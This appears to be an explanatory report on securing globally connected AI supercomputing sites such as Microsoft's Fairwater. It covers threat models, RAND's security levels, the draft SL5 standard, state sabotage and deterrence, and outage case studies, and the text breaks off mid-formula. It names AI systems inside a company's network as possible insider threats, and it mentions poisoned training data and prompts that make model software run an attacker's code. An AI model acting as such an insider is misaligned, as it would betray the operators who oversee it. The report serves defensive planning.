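# Protecting a globally connected AI supercomputing system from cyberattack and sabotage

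## How a global AI computing system is built and how it can fail

A global AI computing system is a group of very large data centres, often in different states or countries, connected by long-distance cables so that they can share work. Companies use these systems to train AI models, which means adjusting billions or trillions of numbers (the model's weights) until the model does its task well, and to run the finished models for the people and businesses that rely on them. AI chips do the arithmetic. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the best-known maker. Everything else on a site supplies the chips with data, electricity and cooling, or passes their results around.

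Microsoft runs one of the largest of these systems, called Fairwater. It has two operating sites roughly 700 miles apart (GeekWire, *What is an AI superfactory*), one in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and one in Fayetteville, Georgia, just south of Atlanta. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025, and Microsoft (2026) declared the first Wisconsin facility fully operational in June 2026. A dedicated fibre network links the two. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft describes them as parts of one machine that can train a single model, with more sites to follow.

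Microsoft has not published a chip count or a power figure for Atlanta, so the research group Epoch AI estimates the system's size from satellite photographs, permits and company statements. Counting only the electricity for computing equipment, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts that site at 636 megawatts (MW), and its *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts the northern site at 369 MW, for a total of about 1,005 MW. Rojas (2026), in *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips skipped backup*, cites an Epoch estimate of 304,279 chips for Atlanta. At the same ratio of chips to power, Wisconsin would have about 176,000 chips, bringing the total to about 480,000. The precision of the Atlanta chip count is misleading because, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time.

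### The parts and what they need from each other

A chip cannot work alone. It sits in a server, a computer that also contains ordinary processors, memory and network cards, and servers stack into racks. A Fairwater rack holds up to 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), and links inside the rack let each chip reach more than 14 terabytes of shared memory. The rack draws about 140 kilowatts, as much as a hundred or so American homes. (At that rate 304,279 chips would take about 590 MW, which fits Epoch's figure for Atlanta tolerably well.)

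The back-end network is the very fast network that connects AI chips so they can work on one job. At Fairwater it carries 800 gigabits per second between chips in different racks. Cable length matters at that speed, so Microsoft built the halls on two storeys. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* describes racks that connect to those above, below and beside them. Storage systems hold the training data, the weights and the checkpoints, which are saved states from which a training run can restart. Fairwater's network will eventually connect exabytes of storage (an exabyte is a million terabytes) and millions of ordinary processor cores for supporting work.

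Two other parts of the system do none of the AI arithmetic. The control plane is the software that decides what runs where and changes the system's settings. The management network is a separate network that operators use to start, stop, monitor and update machines. If the control plane fails, chips that are already busy may well keep computing for a while, but nobody can replace a failed server or start a new job. An intruder in the control plane would be worse, because they could use its authority over every machine to damage all of them. Operators therefore try to keep the control plane and management network separate from the paths that customers use.

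The whole system depends on power and cooling. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, so a 140-kilowatt rack can't fall back on air if its liquid cooling stops flowing. The pumps and chillers also need electricity.

The two Fairwater sites seem to differ in their backup power. Satellite images of the Wisconsin site show backup generators. In Atlanta, Microsoft left out generators, battery backup and duplicate power feeds for the GPUs, and relies on a local grid that it expects to be available 99.99% of the time. That allows about 53 minutes of outage a year, compared with almost nine hours at 99.9%. Either one 53-minute outage or a hundred half-minute outages would fit within that limit, but the short ones would be far worse for a training run that has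 to stop and restart each time.

Long-distance links connect the system's data centres. Light takes about 5.6 milliseconds to travel 700 miles through glass fibre, so a message and its reply take at least 11 milliseconds between Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, and longer in practice because cables do not run straight. Inside a building, the same exchange takes microseconds. Engineers therefore have to divide a job so that the chips exchanging the most data are close together. Microsoft accepts the delay because no single location offers enough land and power.

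The dependencies are also circular. Cooling equipment needs power, the control systems for power and cooling need working computers, and those computers need power and cooling. As Cruzes argues, software can make better use of the physical layers beneath it but cannot overcome their limits.

### Training and serving

In *From Barrier to Bridge*, Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) describe AI training in which tens of thousands of GPUs run in lockstep, making the whole facility "a single correlated load" on the electricity grid. When a training job starts, pauses or fails, the facility's power demand can change by tens to hundreds of megawatts within a second, so a software event there can disturb the wider power supply.

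Lockstep also makes small failures expensive. Suppose that any one chip failure halts the job and that chips fail independently. The average time between halts is then the average life of one chip divided by the number of chips:

time between halts = M / N

If M were five years (43,800 hours), a figure chosen only for illustration, a single 72-chip rack would halt about once every 25 days, and a job across 480,000 chips would halt every five and a half minutes. Doubling the chips' reliability would only lengthen that to eleven minutes, so engineers who want long runs at this scale have to make the job survive failures.

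Serving, also called inference, means answering users' requests with a finished model. Many separate groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work independently, so one group can fail without stopping the rest. But the service must run all day and answer quickly. OpenAI serves around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2025 it split its computing roughly evenly between serving and research, which includes training.

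A company can build a training site almost anywhere with enough power, since no user is waiting for a reply, but once a training run is under way, few other places could take it over. A serving site is harder to place because it benefits from being near users, but its work is easier to shift to another copy of the model. Two apparently conflicting assessments can therefore both be right. Cruzes rates training as the least portable kind of work, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) calls it far less dependent on location than serving.

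Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* contrasts Microsoft's Fairwater sites with an ordinary cloud region, a geographic area in which a provider hosts many tenants (customers or teams whose programs share the infrastructure). But Microsoft designed the sites to switch capacity between training and other AI work, so one failure can affect both.

### One training step and one user request

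In a simple training step, each chip starts with the same weights and fetches its own slice of the training data from storage. It runs the slice through the model, measures how wrong the model's predictions were, and calculates a gradient: a list of the small changes to the weights that would have reduced the error. The chips then exchange gradients over the back-end network, average them, and apply the same change everywhere:

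new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here g₁ to g_N are the gradients from the N chips, and η is a small number that sets the size of the change. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so training them also involves splitting the model across chips, which adds more exchanges within each step.

For a training step to succeed, storage must deliver the right data, power and coolant must hold steady, the network must carry every gradient, and every chip must finish. The other chips sit idle until the slowest one is done. The arithmetic must also be right, because a wrong gradient from one chip enters the average that updates every chip's weights. Dividing by the number of chips shrinks a small error to almost nothing, but a hardware error in the leading digits of a number can be large enough to distort the average.

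A user's request takes a different route, starting on a phone or laptop, which looks up the provider's address and connects to it over the public internet. Software at the entrance checks the user's account, and routing software then picks a site and a group of chips where the control plane has already loaded the model's weights from storage into memory. The chips process the question and produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes another pass through the whole model, and the system sends the text back as the chips produce it.

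If a chip dies halfway through answering a question, the routing software can send the question to another copy of the model, and the user notices a pause. Failures in the account check, the routing software and the control plane are more dangerous, because every copy may rely on the same ones. A request can also pass through every layer normally and still return a bad answer if someone or something has altered the weights.

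### How concentrated the largest sites are

As of late 2026, Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The table lists the five largest by power. Epoch measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, an older AI chip.

| Site | Chip owner | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
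| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

These five sites account for 28% of the tracked power. The tracked sites hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%), so the top five probably have about an eighth of the world total. Colossus 2 alone would have about 4%. Epoch's estimates place Atlanta well ahead of Wisconsin, although Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called Wisconsin home to "the world's most powerful supercomputer" in June 2026.

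Ownership of AI computing is much more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing they use, so their work depends on the security of other companies' buildings. A single site can also hold a much larger share of its owner's AI computing than of the world's. CNA's *Microsoft plans 38 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032* cites a Bloomberg report that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts serve AI-specific chips. If Bloomberg and Epoch measure power the same way, the Atlanta site alone has nearly a third of Microsoft's AI capacity.

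The amount of computing capacity that could be lost at a single site is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that Fairwater Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW in 2028, more than twice what both Fairwater sites have now. The schedule is uncertain, as Epoch expects the second Wisconsin building in February 2027, while Microsoft gives 2028.

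### What security means here

Security engineers sort harm into three categories, one of which is loss of confidentiality. Confidentiality means that only people and programs with permission can read the system's data, code and models. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality and can then run the model elsewhere, while the original keeps working normally.

Integrity means that the system's computations, data, code and models are correct and unaltered. A chip with a hidden defect can violate integrity by multiplying numbers incorrectly without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. An intruder who edits the training data also violates it.

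Availability means that the system works when its users need it. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. According to Brookings, the company confirmed structural damage and interrupted power, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage as well.

Protecting one of these properties can weaken another. Storing copies of the weights at more sites helps a service survive the loss of a building, but it also gives a thief more places to try. Cutting a site off from the network may stop a theft, but it also stops the service.

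### Faults, attacks and sabotage

A fault is a failure that nobody intended, such as a worn-out part, a software bug or an operator's mistake. An attack is a deliberate attempt to break confidentiality, integrity or availability. Sabotage is deliberate damage to a system's integrity or availability, by digital or physical means. Stealing weights is therefore an attack but not sabotage, while the drone strikes were both.

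A fault and an act of sabotage can look the same from inside the system, because the instruments record effects rather than causes. Bashir and colleagues report that in July 2024 a single fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused about 1.5 gigawatts of data centre load to drop off the grid within seconds. The meters in those buildings would have recorded much the same disturbance if someone had damaged the line on purpose. A wrong gradient may come from a manufacturing defect or from tampered firmware, the low-level software inside a device. A link may keep dropping because of a dirty connector or because somebody has interfered with it.

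The number of chips makes sabotage even harder to distinguish from ordinary failure. At the illustrative five-year chip life, 480,000 chips would produce about 260 failures a day, nearly all from ordinary causes. Operators who treated each one as an attack would never finish a training run, so they replace the part and continue. A patient saboteur can hide among these routine repairs. The records that might show whether a failure was deliberate are not fully reliable, because an intruder who has reached the management network may be able to change them.

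A run can stop because of a fault or sabotage, and the two call for different responses. After a fault, it makes sense to replace the broken part and restart quickly, because all the other chips sit idle in the meantime. After sabotage, a quick restart may erase the evidence and give the intruder control of the machine again. Engineers usually have to choose a response before they know the cause.

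## Deciding what to defend and against whom

An operator can settle some of these choices before anything goes wrong, usually with a threat model. This is a written account of what a system has to keep doing, who might want to stop or corrupt it, and how they could get in. Without one, operators tend to spend money on the threats their security teams already know, and may require strong passwords but leave a loading bay unlocked.

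### From functions to a level of protection

The operator first asks how long each of the system's functions could stop, or how wrong its results could be, before the harm became serious. A training campus can tolerate a day's pause but has to finish its run with correct weights. A serving region has to answer within seconds at any hour. People tend to forget some functions until they need them, such as proving who the real administrators are after an intruder has stolen their passwords.

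The next step is to identify the assets each function depends on. Answering a user's question depends on the weights, the account check, the routing software, the control plane, power, cooling, and the few people who know how to repair each of these. Some assets have no fixed location, such as the know-how behind better AI models, some of which could be passed on in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the US research organisation RAND, identifies 44 routes by which this know-how could leak.

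An attacker's resources are easier to estimate than who will attack. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by RAND (2024), therefore sorts attackers by resources. From least to most, the groups are amateurs; professionals looking for easy targets; organised criminals and insiders; the ordinary operations of leading state hacking groups; and the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority. For the top two groups, the cost of developing an attack from scratch overstates what the attacker would spend, because states reuse tools they have already paid for.

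AI is making these categories less stable. In a case CyberScoop reported in September 2026, attackers used one stolen developer token (a digital key that lets software log in) to take full control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes attackers who used AI to work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. A list of likely attackers may therefore need revising every few months. The AI systems a company runs inside its own network also belong on the list, as possible insiders.

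The operator then lists the routes in. RAND found 38 for the theft of weights alone, and most of them involve one of the following:

- Insiders, whom an attacker may bribe, blackmail or plant as job candidates.
- Suppliers of equipment, software or services, whose products may arrive already compromised.
- Networks, through stolen passwords, unpatched software or flaws that only the attacker knows about.
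- Physical access, from a hidden device to an armed break-in. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.
- Emissions, meaning the radio signals, power use or timing of a machine, which can reveal the secrets it is processing.
- Hostile inputs, such as a prompt that makes the software behind a model run an attacker's code.

To judge how likely each route is to work, the researchers asked experts to score it from 1 to 5 for each kind of attacker. In announcing the study, RAND (2024) gave the example of finding and exploiting a flaw in a company's machine-learning software: an amateur might have less than a 20% chance, and the most capable state more than 80%. These are odds for a single operation against an average technology company with basic security, and repeated attempts add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then

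chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If twenty independent attacks each have a 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. Planners who dismiss weak attackers one at a time will therefore underestimate the risk they pose together.

The operator next ranks the consequences, and has to go beyond the study to do so because it leaves out attacks on integrity and availability. The ranking depends on how large each kind of harm is, how long recovery takes, and whether recovery is possible at all. For example, an operator can restore service after an outage but can't undo the theft of the weights.

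Finally, the operator chooses a level of protection for each asset. RAND generally assigns a defence to the lowest level at which the expected attackers could realistically use the route it blocks. Eight of the 38 routes are covered only by the defences against states, because less capable attackers probably cannot use them. Strength against one route does not make up for weakness against another, so perfect software security doesn't help if a less protected copy of the weights is on a test server.

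### The five security levels

The resulting scale runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 |
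| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

Adding layers of defense lowers an attacker's chance of success, as a rough calculation shows. If a very good attacker has an 80% chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through two is 64%, through four 41%, and through eight 17%. This calculation assumes that the layers are independent. If one administrator's account can switch off all eight, a thief needs only that account. Engineers also worry about this kind of common-cause failure in backup power.

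The definition of SL5 is weaker than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers its level is meant to stop, whereas one at SL5 could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts it interviewed broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off all attackers, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most determined states.

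### Where AI developers stand

Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which works with leading AI companies. In a May 2025 talk, she personally estimated that most of those companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some much lower (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*).

Progress since then looks modest. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported security assessments that put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. The rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Better evidence for the broad conclusion comes from Anthropic itself, which conceded in an August risk report that its protections would not stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, as Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese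 and other government hackers*. Anthropic added that it did not think any leading developer had reached the necessary level. OpenAI responded that it treats model security as a main priority and protects its models in several layers, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

A single security level hides some variation in a company's defences. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, also places the leading companies at about SL3, but credits Anthropic with some SL4 measures, such as allowing only approved programs to run. It also lists lapses at Anthropic: in March 2026 the company mistakenly published source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, and in April unauthorised users reached its unreleased Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access.

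RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 measures that a company could put in place within six to 12 months to reach SL3. Going further is harder, because a company must isolate systems, restrict staff and vet suppliers while competitors release new models. Anthropic said it had delayed its next training run by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work, according to ynet's *האקרים סינים עלולים לגנוב את הטכנולוגיה שמאחורי ChatGPT וקלוד*.

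All these ratings concern theft. A company could reach SL4 for its weights and still lose a data centre to a damaged transformer.

### The draft standard for SL5

The most detailed plan for the top level is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft that the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026 as version 0.1. The task force is a non-profit whose technical group has about 100 members from AI companies, data centre operators and government. By 2028 or 2029, it wants AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

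The assumed attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They have years to work, up to $1 billion to spend, and access their state has built up over decades. The draft aims to protect the most capable models, research secrets, the data that goes into models (which an attacker could poison) and model outputs (which an attacker could use to train an imitation). Its goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability, so it is broader than the 2024 scale.

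The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations already follow. An overlay keeps the original text of each control and fills in its blanks. For example, one control requires two authorised people to approve certain commands, but leaves each organisation to decide which ones. The overlay applies this control to operations on protected models and their encryption keys, and requires one of the two people to come from the highest tier of vetted staff. A company that already follows the catalogue can see exactly what SL5 would add.

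This first version covers only measures that take years to arrange, because a company cannot rebuild a data centre or redesign a chip in an emergency. Arnold (2025) likewise argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure sites take years to build, while AI models improve over months. The draft also sets requirements for chips and for an isolated network.

Its physical rules come from the standards for rooms in which US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. Any machine with a network path to protected information has to sit inside a "Red Zone", an enclosure with no gaps in its walls, floor or ceiling and no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding blocks radio signals, and filtered power lines prevent anyone from inferring secrets from changes in electricity use. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, and they enter through a small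 chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops one person from following another inside. The number of these rules a site needs depends on its threat model. An operator worried about sabotage as well as theft has to adopt more of them.

The personnel rules sort every job into one of five tiers. Only people in the top tier may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. All staff fill in a background form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and people in the top two tiers and their references are also interviewed. The company repeats the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest.

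Thiergart and colleagues are candid about what they have not solved:

- Private vetting may not be good enough against this attacker, because companies lack the records and legal powers of a government.
- Nobody can yet reliably detect hostile content in training data.
- Long-distance links between sites may be impossible to secure against a state. Companies might then have to carry large transfers on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model across distant sites, as Microsoft means to do between Wisconsin and Atlanta.

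The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and it is unclear how much assurance that gives. Another open question is how to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression that separate Red Zones may share, which matters a good deal for preventing sabotage.

### Neglected routes and cheap attacks

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, looked for the weaknesses that defenders most often overlook. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, draws on input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It picks out threats that are peculiar to AI hardware, that take a state's abilities, or for which no single supplier is responsible. Three stand out:

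- Emissions from AI chips, which outside researchers can hardly study because manufacturers keep the designs secret.
- Tampering with hardware before installation, including cables, cooling and power equipment.
- Moving stolen weights out of the building, perhaps through the management network, which receives less scrutiny than the main one.

The size of the weights makes them harder to steal, because nobody can memorise several terabytes and sending that much data out unnoticed is difficult. An attacker who wants to disable the site does not need to take the weights out.

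Grunewald and Brass Gershovich recommend a security standard for AI data centres, public money for defensive research, sharing of incident reports between companies and governments, and moving the supply of key parts out of China. They expect companies to underinvest in security if left alone, because some of the harm from a breach falls on a company's country or competitors rather than on the company itself. OpenAI, for instance, chose not to notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

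Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, described a 2025 report by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. After a year of research, which included visiting one large data centre with former special forces personnel, they concluded that all of the top AI data centres were open to both theft and sabotage. One attack, whose details they redacted, might cost $20,000 and put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. They also learned of a real attempt against a single component that would have closed a site for months had it succeeded.

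OpenAI replied that the claims about its own security were unclear and appeared outdated. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, broadly agreed with the report. He argued that criminal gangs had already broken into Nvidia and that China's intelligence services are far more capable. His argument supports the claim about theft, as do Anthropic's later admission and the IAPS study. It is not evidence for or against the $20,000 figure, which outsiders cannot check.

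But the long outage is believable even without that figure. Many critical parts come mostly or entirely from China, and some have waiting lists of several years. If a site has no spare, the outage lasts until a replacement arrives, however little the attacker spent. An operator can test this part of the Gladstone report without seeing the redacted pages by listing each component that could stop the site, its delivery time, and the number of spares on hand.

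### Why a state might prefer sabotage

Theft is most useful to a country that is behind. Thiergart argues that once two rivals are level, each gains little by stealing the other's model but may gain a great deal by delaying the other's progress. The incentive to delay a rival grows if AI systems begin to do most AI research, because each improvement then speeds up the next.

The effect of a delay depends on the pace of progress. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every T months and sabotage holds one side back by d months. Then

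lead of the other side = 2^(d / T)

If capability doubles every seven months, a six-month delay leaves the rival about 1.8 times as capable as the delayed project. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same delay would leave the rival 64 times as capable. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows whether progress would continue so smoothly. Thiergart says nobody knows how long a sabotaged project could take to recover without losing permanently.

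Covert sabotage may suit an attacker better than an explosion. A hidden fault that makes a training run slightly worse wastes the victim's chips and time, and the victim may blame its own engineers. A spy wants the run to succeed, because a ruined model is not worth stealing. But the same intruder could spend a year quietly copying what it finds, then turn to sabotage when its government decides that the rival is getting too far ahead. Operators who find a spy in the network should also look for anything the spy could use for sabotage.

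### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this incentive. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argued that a state developing AI far beyond human ability might dominate all others, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, so its rivals would try to stop it. Rivals could sabotage the project relatively easily, with options from covert cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on data centres. Each state should therefore expect others to sabotage any bid for dominance, and should hold back. They thought the leading AI powers were already in this position, and wanted states to make it more stable by spelling out how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

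Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the nuclear comparison fails. A missile launch is visible and its results are certain, whereas a state may not know how close a rival's AI project is to success or whether attacking it would do lasting damage. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that if AI research suddenly sped up, a rival waiting for clear signs of superhuman AI could act too late, so the forbidden step has to come earlier and be something others can observe. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence has worked before without exact red lines and that the alternatives are worse.

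Whether MAIM would work depends largely on how quickly a sabotaged project would recover. The threat would not deter a company that could restart elsewhere within a week. A threatened loss of a year would be serious, but it would also make striking first more tempting. A state that can no longer reach a rival's training run through the network because of strong defences may give up, or it may consider bombing the building. MAIM therefore seems fragile, and an operator would be unwise to rely on it for protection. But both its supporters and its critics take seriously the idea that states would try to sabotage AI projects, so a large training site needs to include state sabotage in its threat model.

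### Two sites, two threat tables

Consider a training campus that is three months into a run on its company's most capable model. Its threat table might look like this.

| Rank | Threat | Likely attacker and route | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copying the weights | State, through an insider or stolen account | Permanent |
| 2 | Slow corruption of the run | State, through altered data, code or firmware | Weeks of work lost, or a flawed model in use |
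| 3 | Disabling a part that has no spare | State, through a supplier or contractor | Months offline |
| 4 | Brief power or network failure | Usually a fault | Hours of work lost since the last checkpoint |

Now take a region that answers requests from ten million users, with a finished model in several buildings.

| Rank | Threat | Likely attacker and route | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of the account check, routing or control plane | Criminals with an administrator's login, or a faulty update | Every user loses service within minutes |
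| 2 | Altered weights or software | Insider or software supplier | Wrong answers until somebody notices |
| 3 | Copying the weights | State or criminals, through internet-facing software | Permanent, but usually a less capable model |
| 4 | Loss of one building | Fault, fire or physical attack | Slower service while the others take over |

The rankings are judgements, and the most debatable is the third row of the second table, which relies on the argument in *Closing the AI Security Gap* that a company's most capable and dangerous models are probably the ones it keeps for internal use. A company that serves its best model to the public should move theft to the top.

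The tables lead to different instructions for the night shift at each site. If something looks wrong at the training campus, staff should pause the run and preserve the evidence, because a day's delay does much less harm than three weeks of corrupted training. At the serving region, they should first move users to a copy they have reason to trust, then investigate the suspect machines.

The choice of security level also differs between the campus and the serving region. The campus can aim for SL5, at least in principle, because the draft standard's isolated network supports training and internal use. The serving region has to accept inputs from strangers on the internet, and in RAND's view, companies need more research before they can serve models to the public at SL5. RAND's version of SL5 also puts security well ahead of availability. Staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated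 network, even to fix an urgent fault. A training team can accept that rule, but a hospital that relies on the service may not be able to. The security level does not set a target for availability, so the region needs a separate one, such as a maximum number of minutes offline each year.

Some sites will need both tables. At Fairwater, for example, the same chips could hold a secret model one month and process queries from the public the next. Before each switch, the operator has to decide which table applies and check that nothing from the previous job remains on the machines.

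## Dividing the system so that one error or update cannot stop all of it

An operator makes such a switch through the control plane. Using one control plane for every site has advantages, but it spreads mistakes as quickly as correct instructions. A single scheduler can assign work queued in Wisconsin to idle chips in Georgia, and one team of experts can maintain the control plane and install each security fix once. But a typo that would disable only one machine if a technician made it there can stop every machine if it is made in a program that controls them all.

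Control planes also fail more often than the machines they manage. *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, explains that they have more components and depend on more other systems. For example, starting a new copy of a model requires a scheduler, an account check, storage, network settings and an address record, and any of these can fail.

### What shared causes do to a backup

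Suppose a company has two sites, each down 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. That comes to about 32 seconds a year, which would be acceptable for most services.

Now suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that hits both sites, such as a bad update or an expired certificate. Reliability engineers call this share β. If each site is down a fraction q of the time,

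both down = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is one in ten thousand, and the second is less than one in a million. Both sites are then down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year, almost all of it from shared causes. That is about a hundred times longer than if their failures were independent.

| Share of failures that hit every site | Two sites, both down | Three sites, all down |
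|---|---|---|
| None | 32 seconds a year | 0.03 seconds a year |
| 1% | 5.8 minutes a year | 5.3 minutes a year |
| 10% | 53 minutes a year | 53 minutes a year |

A third site makes almost no difference when shared causes are common. Cutting β, the fraction of failures that come from shared causes, from a tenth to a hundredth removes 47 minutes of outage a year and may cost much less than building another site. An operator can't measure β directly but can estimate it by counting how many past incidents would have reached the other site too. That estimate leaves out any shared cause that has never struck.

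### An empty address record in Virginia

Programs find each other through DNS, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of the machines behind it. On the night of 19 October 2025, the DNS record for DynamoDB went blank in Northern Virginia, the most popular AWS region according to InfoQ (2025). DynamoDB is a database in which many other AWS services keep their own data.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) describes a program called the Planner, which regularly wrote a plan for the region listing which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, ran in separate availability zones and wrote these plans into DNS. AWS used a single plan for the region because that made capacity much simpler to manage.

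1. One Enactor fell far behind, retrying update after update. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in place, and it did not check again.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans. A faster Enactor picked up one of them and applied it everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor reached the region's main database address and replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The faster Enactor ran its usual clean-up, which deletes very old plans, and so deleted the plan now in use.
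5. All the addresses vanished from the record, and the system was left in a state that no Enactor could repair.

Three Enactors in three zones would have survived the loss of a building. But they all ran the same code and wrote to the same record, and the failure occurred when one overtook another, which could not have happened with only one Enactor.

Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and had restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, a little over two and a half hours after the failure began, but the disruption lasted almost 12 more hours. The delay came from the system that launches new virtual machines, the rented computers that customers use. Every physical server has to check in with a manager program every few minutes to keep a lease, and it cannot accept new virtual machines without one. The check relied on DynamoDB, so leases had been lapsing since midnight.

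When the database came back, the manager tried to renew the leases across the region and got stuck in what AWS calls congestive collapse. In an example with invented numbers, the manager can renew 1,000 leases a minute, each attempt expires after five minutes, and 20,000 attempts are waiting. The manager renews the first 5,000 in time. The other 15,000 expire before their turn, fail, and go to the back of a queue that takes 15 minutes to clear, so the manager keeps running at full capacity without renewing any more leases.

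AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the manager's machines, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease. But a backlog of network settings had built up, so new virtual machines started without working connections. Some of these machines failed health checks that ran too early, and the system automatically took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 by switching off the automatic response to failed checks.

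Customers' existing virtual machines in the region ran normally throughout, so customers were unaffected if they needed nothing new from the control plane and their programs did not use the database or the load balancers.

### A traffic shift at Microsoft

The outage of 12 November 2026 began with a change that Microsoft made in July to the Windows software on its gateway servers, the machines through which requests enter Microsoft 365. The change was meant to fix an earlier problem. It went out in stages over several weeks and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to a statement by Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, reported in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). But it contained a defect called lock contention, in which many tasks wait for the same resource and block each other. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft's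 load tests had concentrated on weaker ones.

At 1:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing fault in the eastern United States made Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, time out. Automatic failover moved its traffic to a second gateway, which also served the email system Exchange Online. According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, isolated servers in some regions began to fail soon afterwards. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service. The main outage began at 16:20 UTC, as North America's working day reached its peak.

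When a server stopped responding, the traffic system did its normal job and sent the users elsewhere. If a fraction f of the servers is missing and total traffic stays the same, then

load on each remaining server = normal load / (1 − f)

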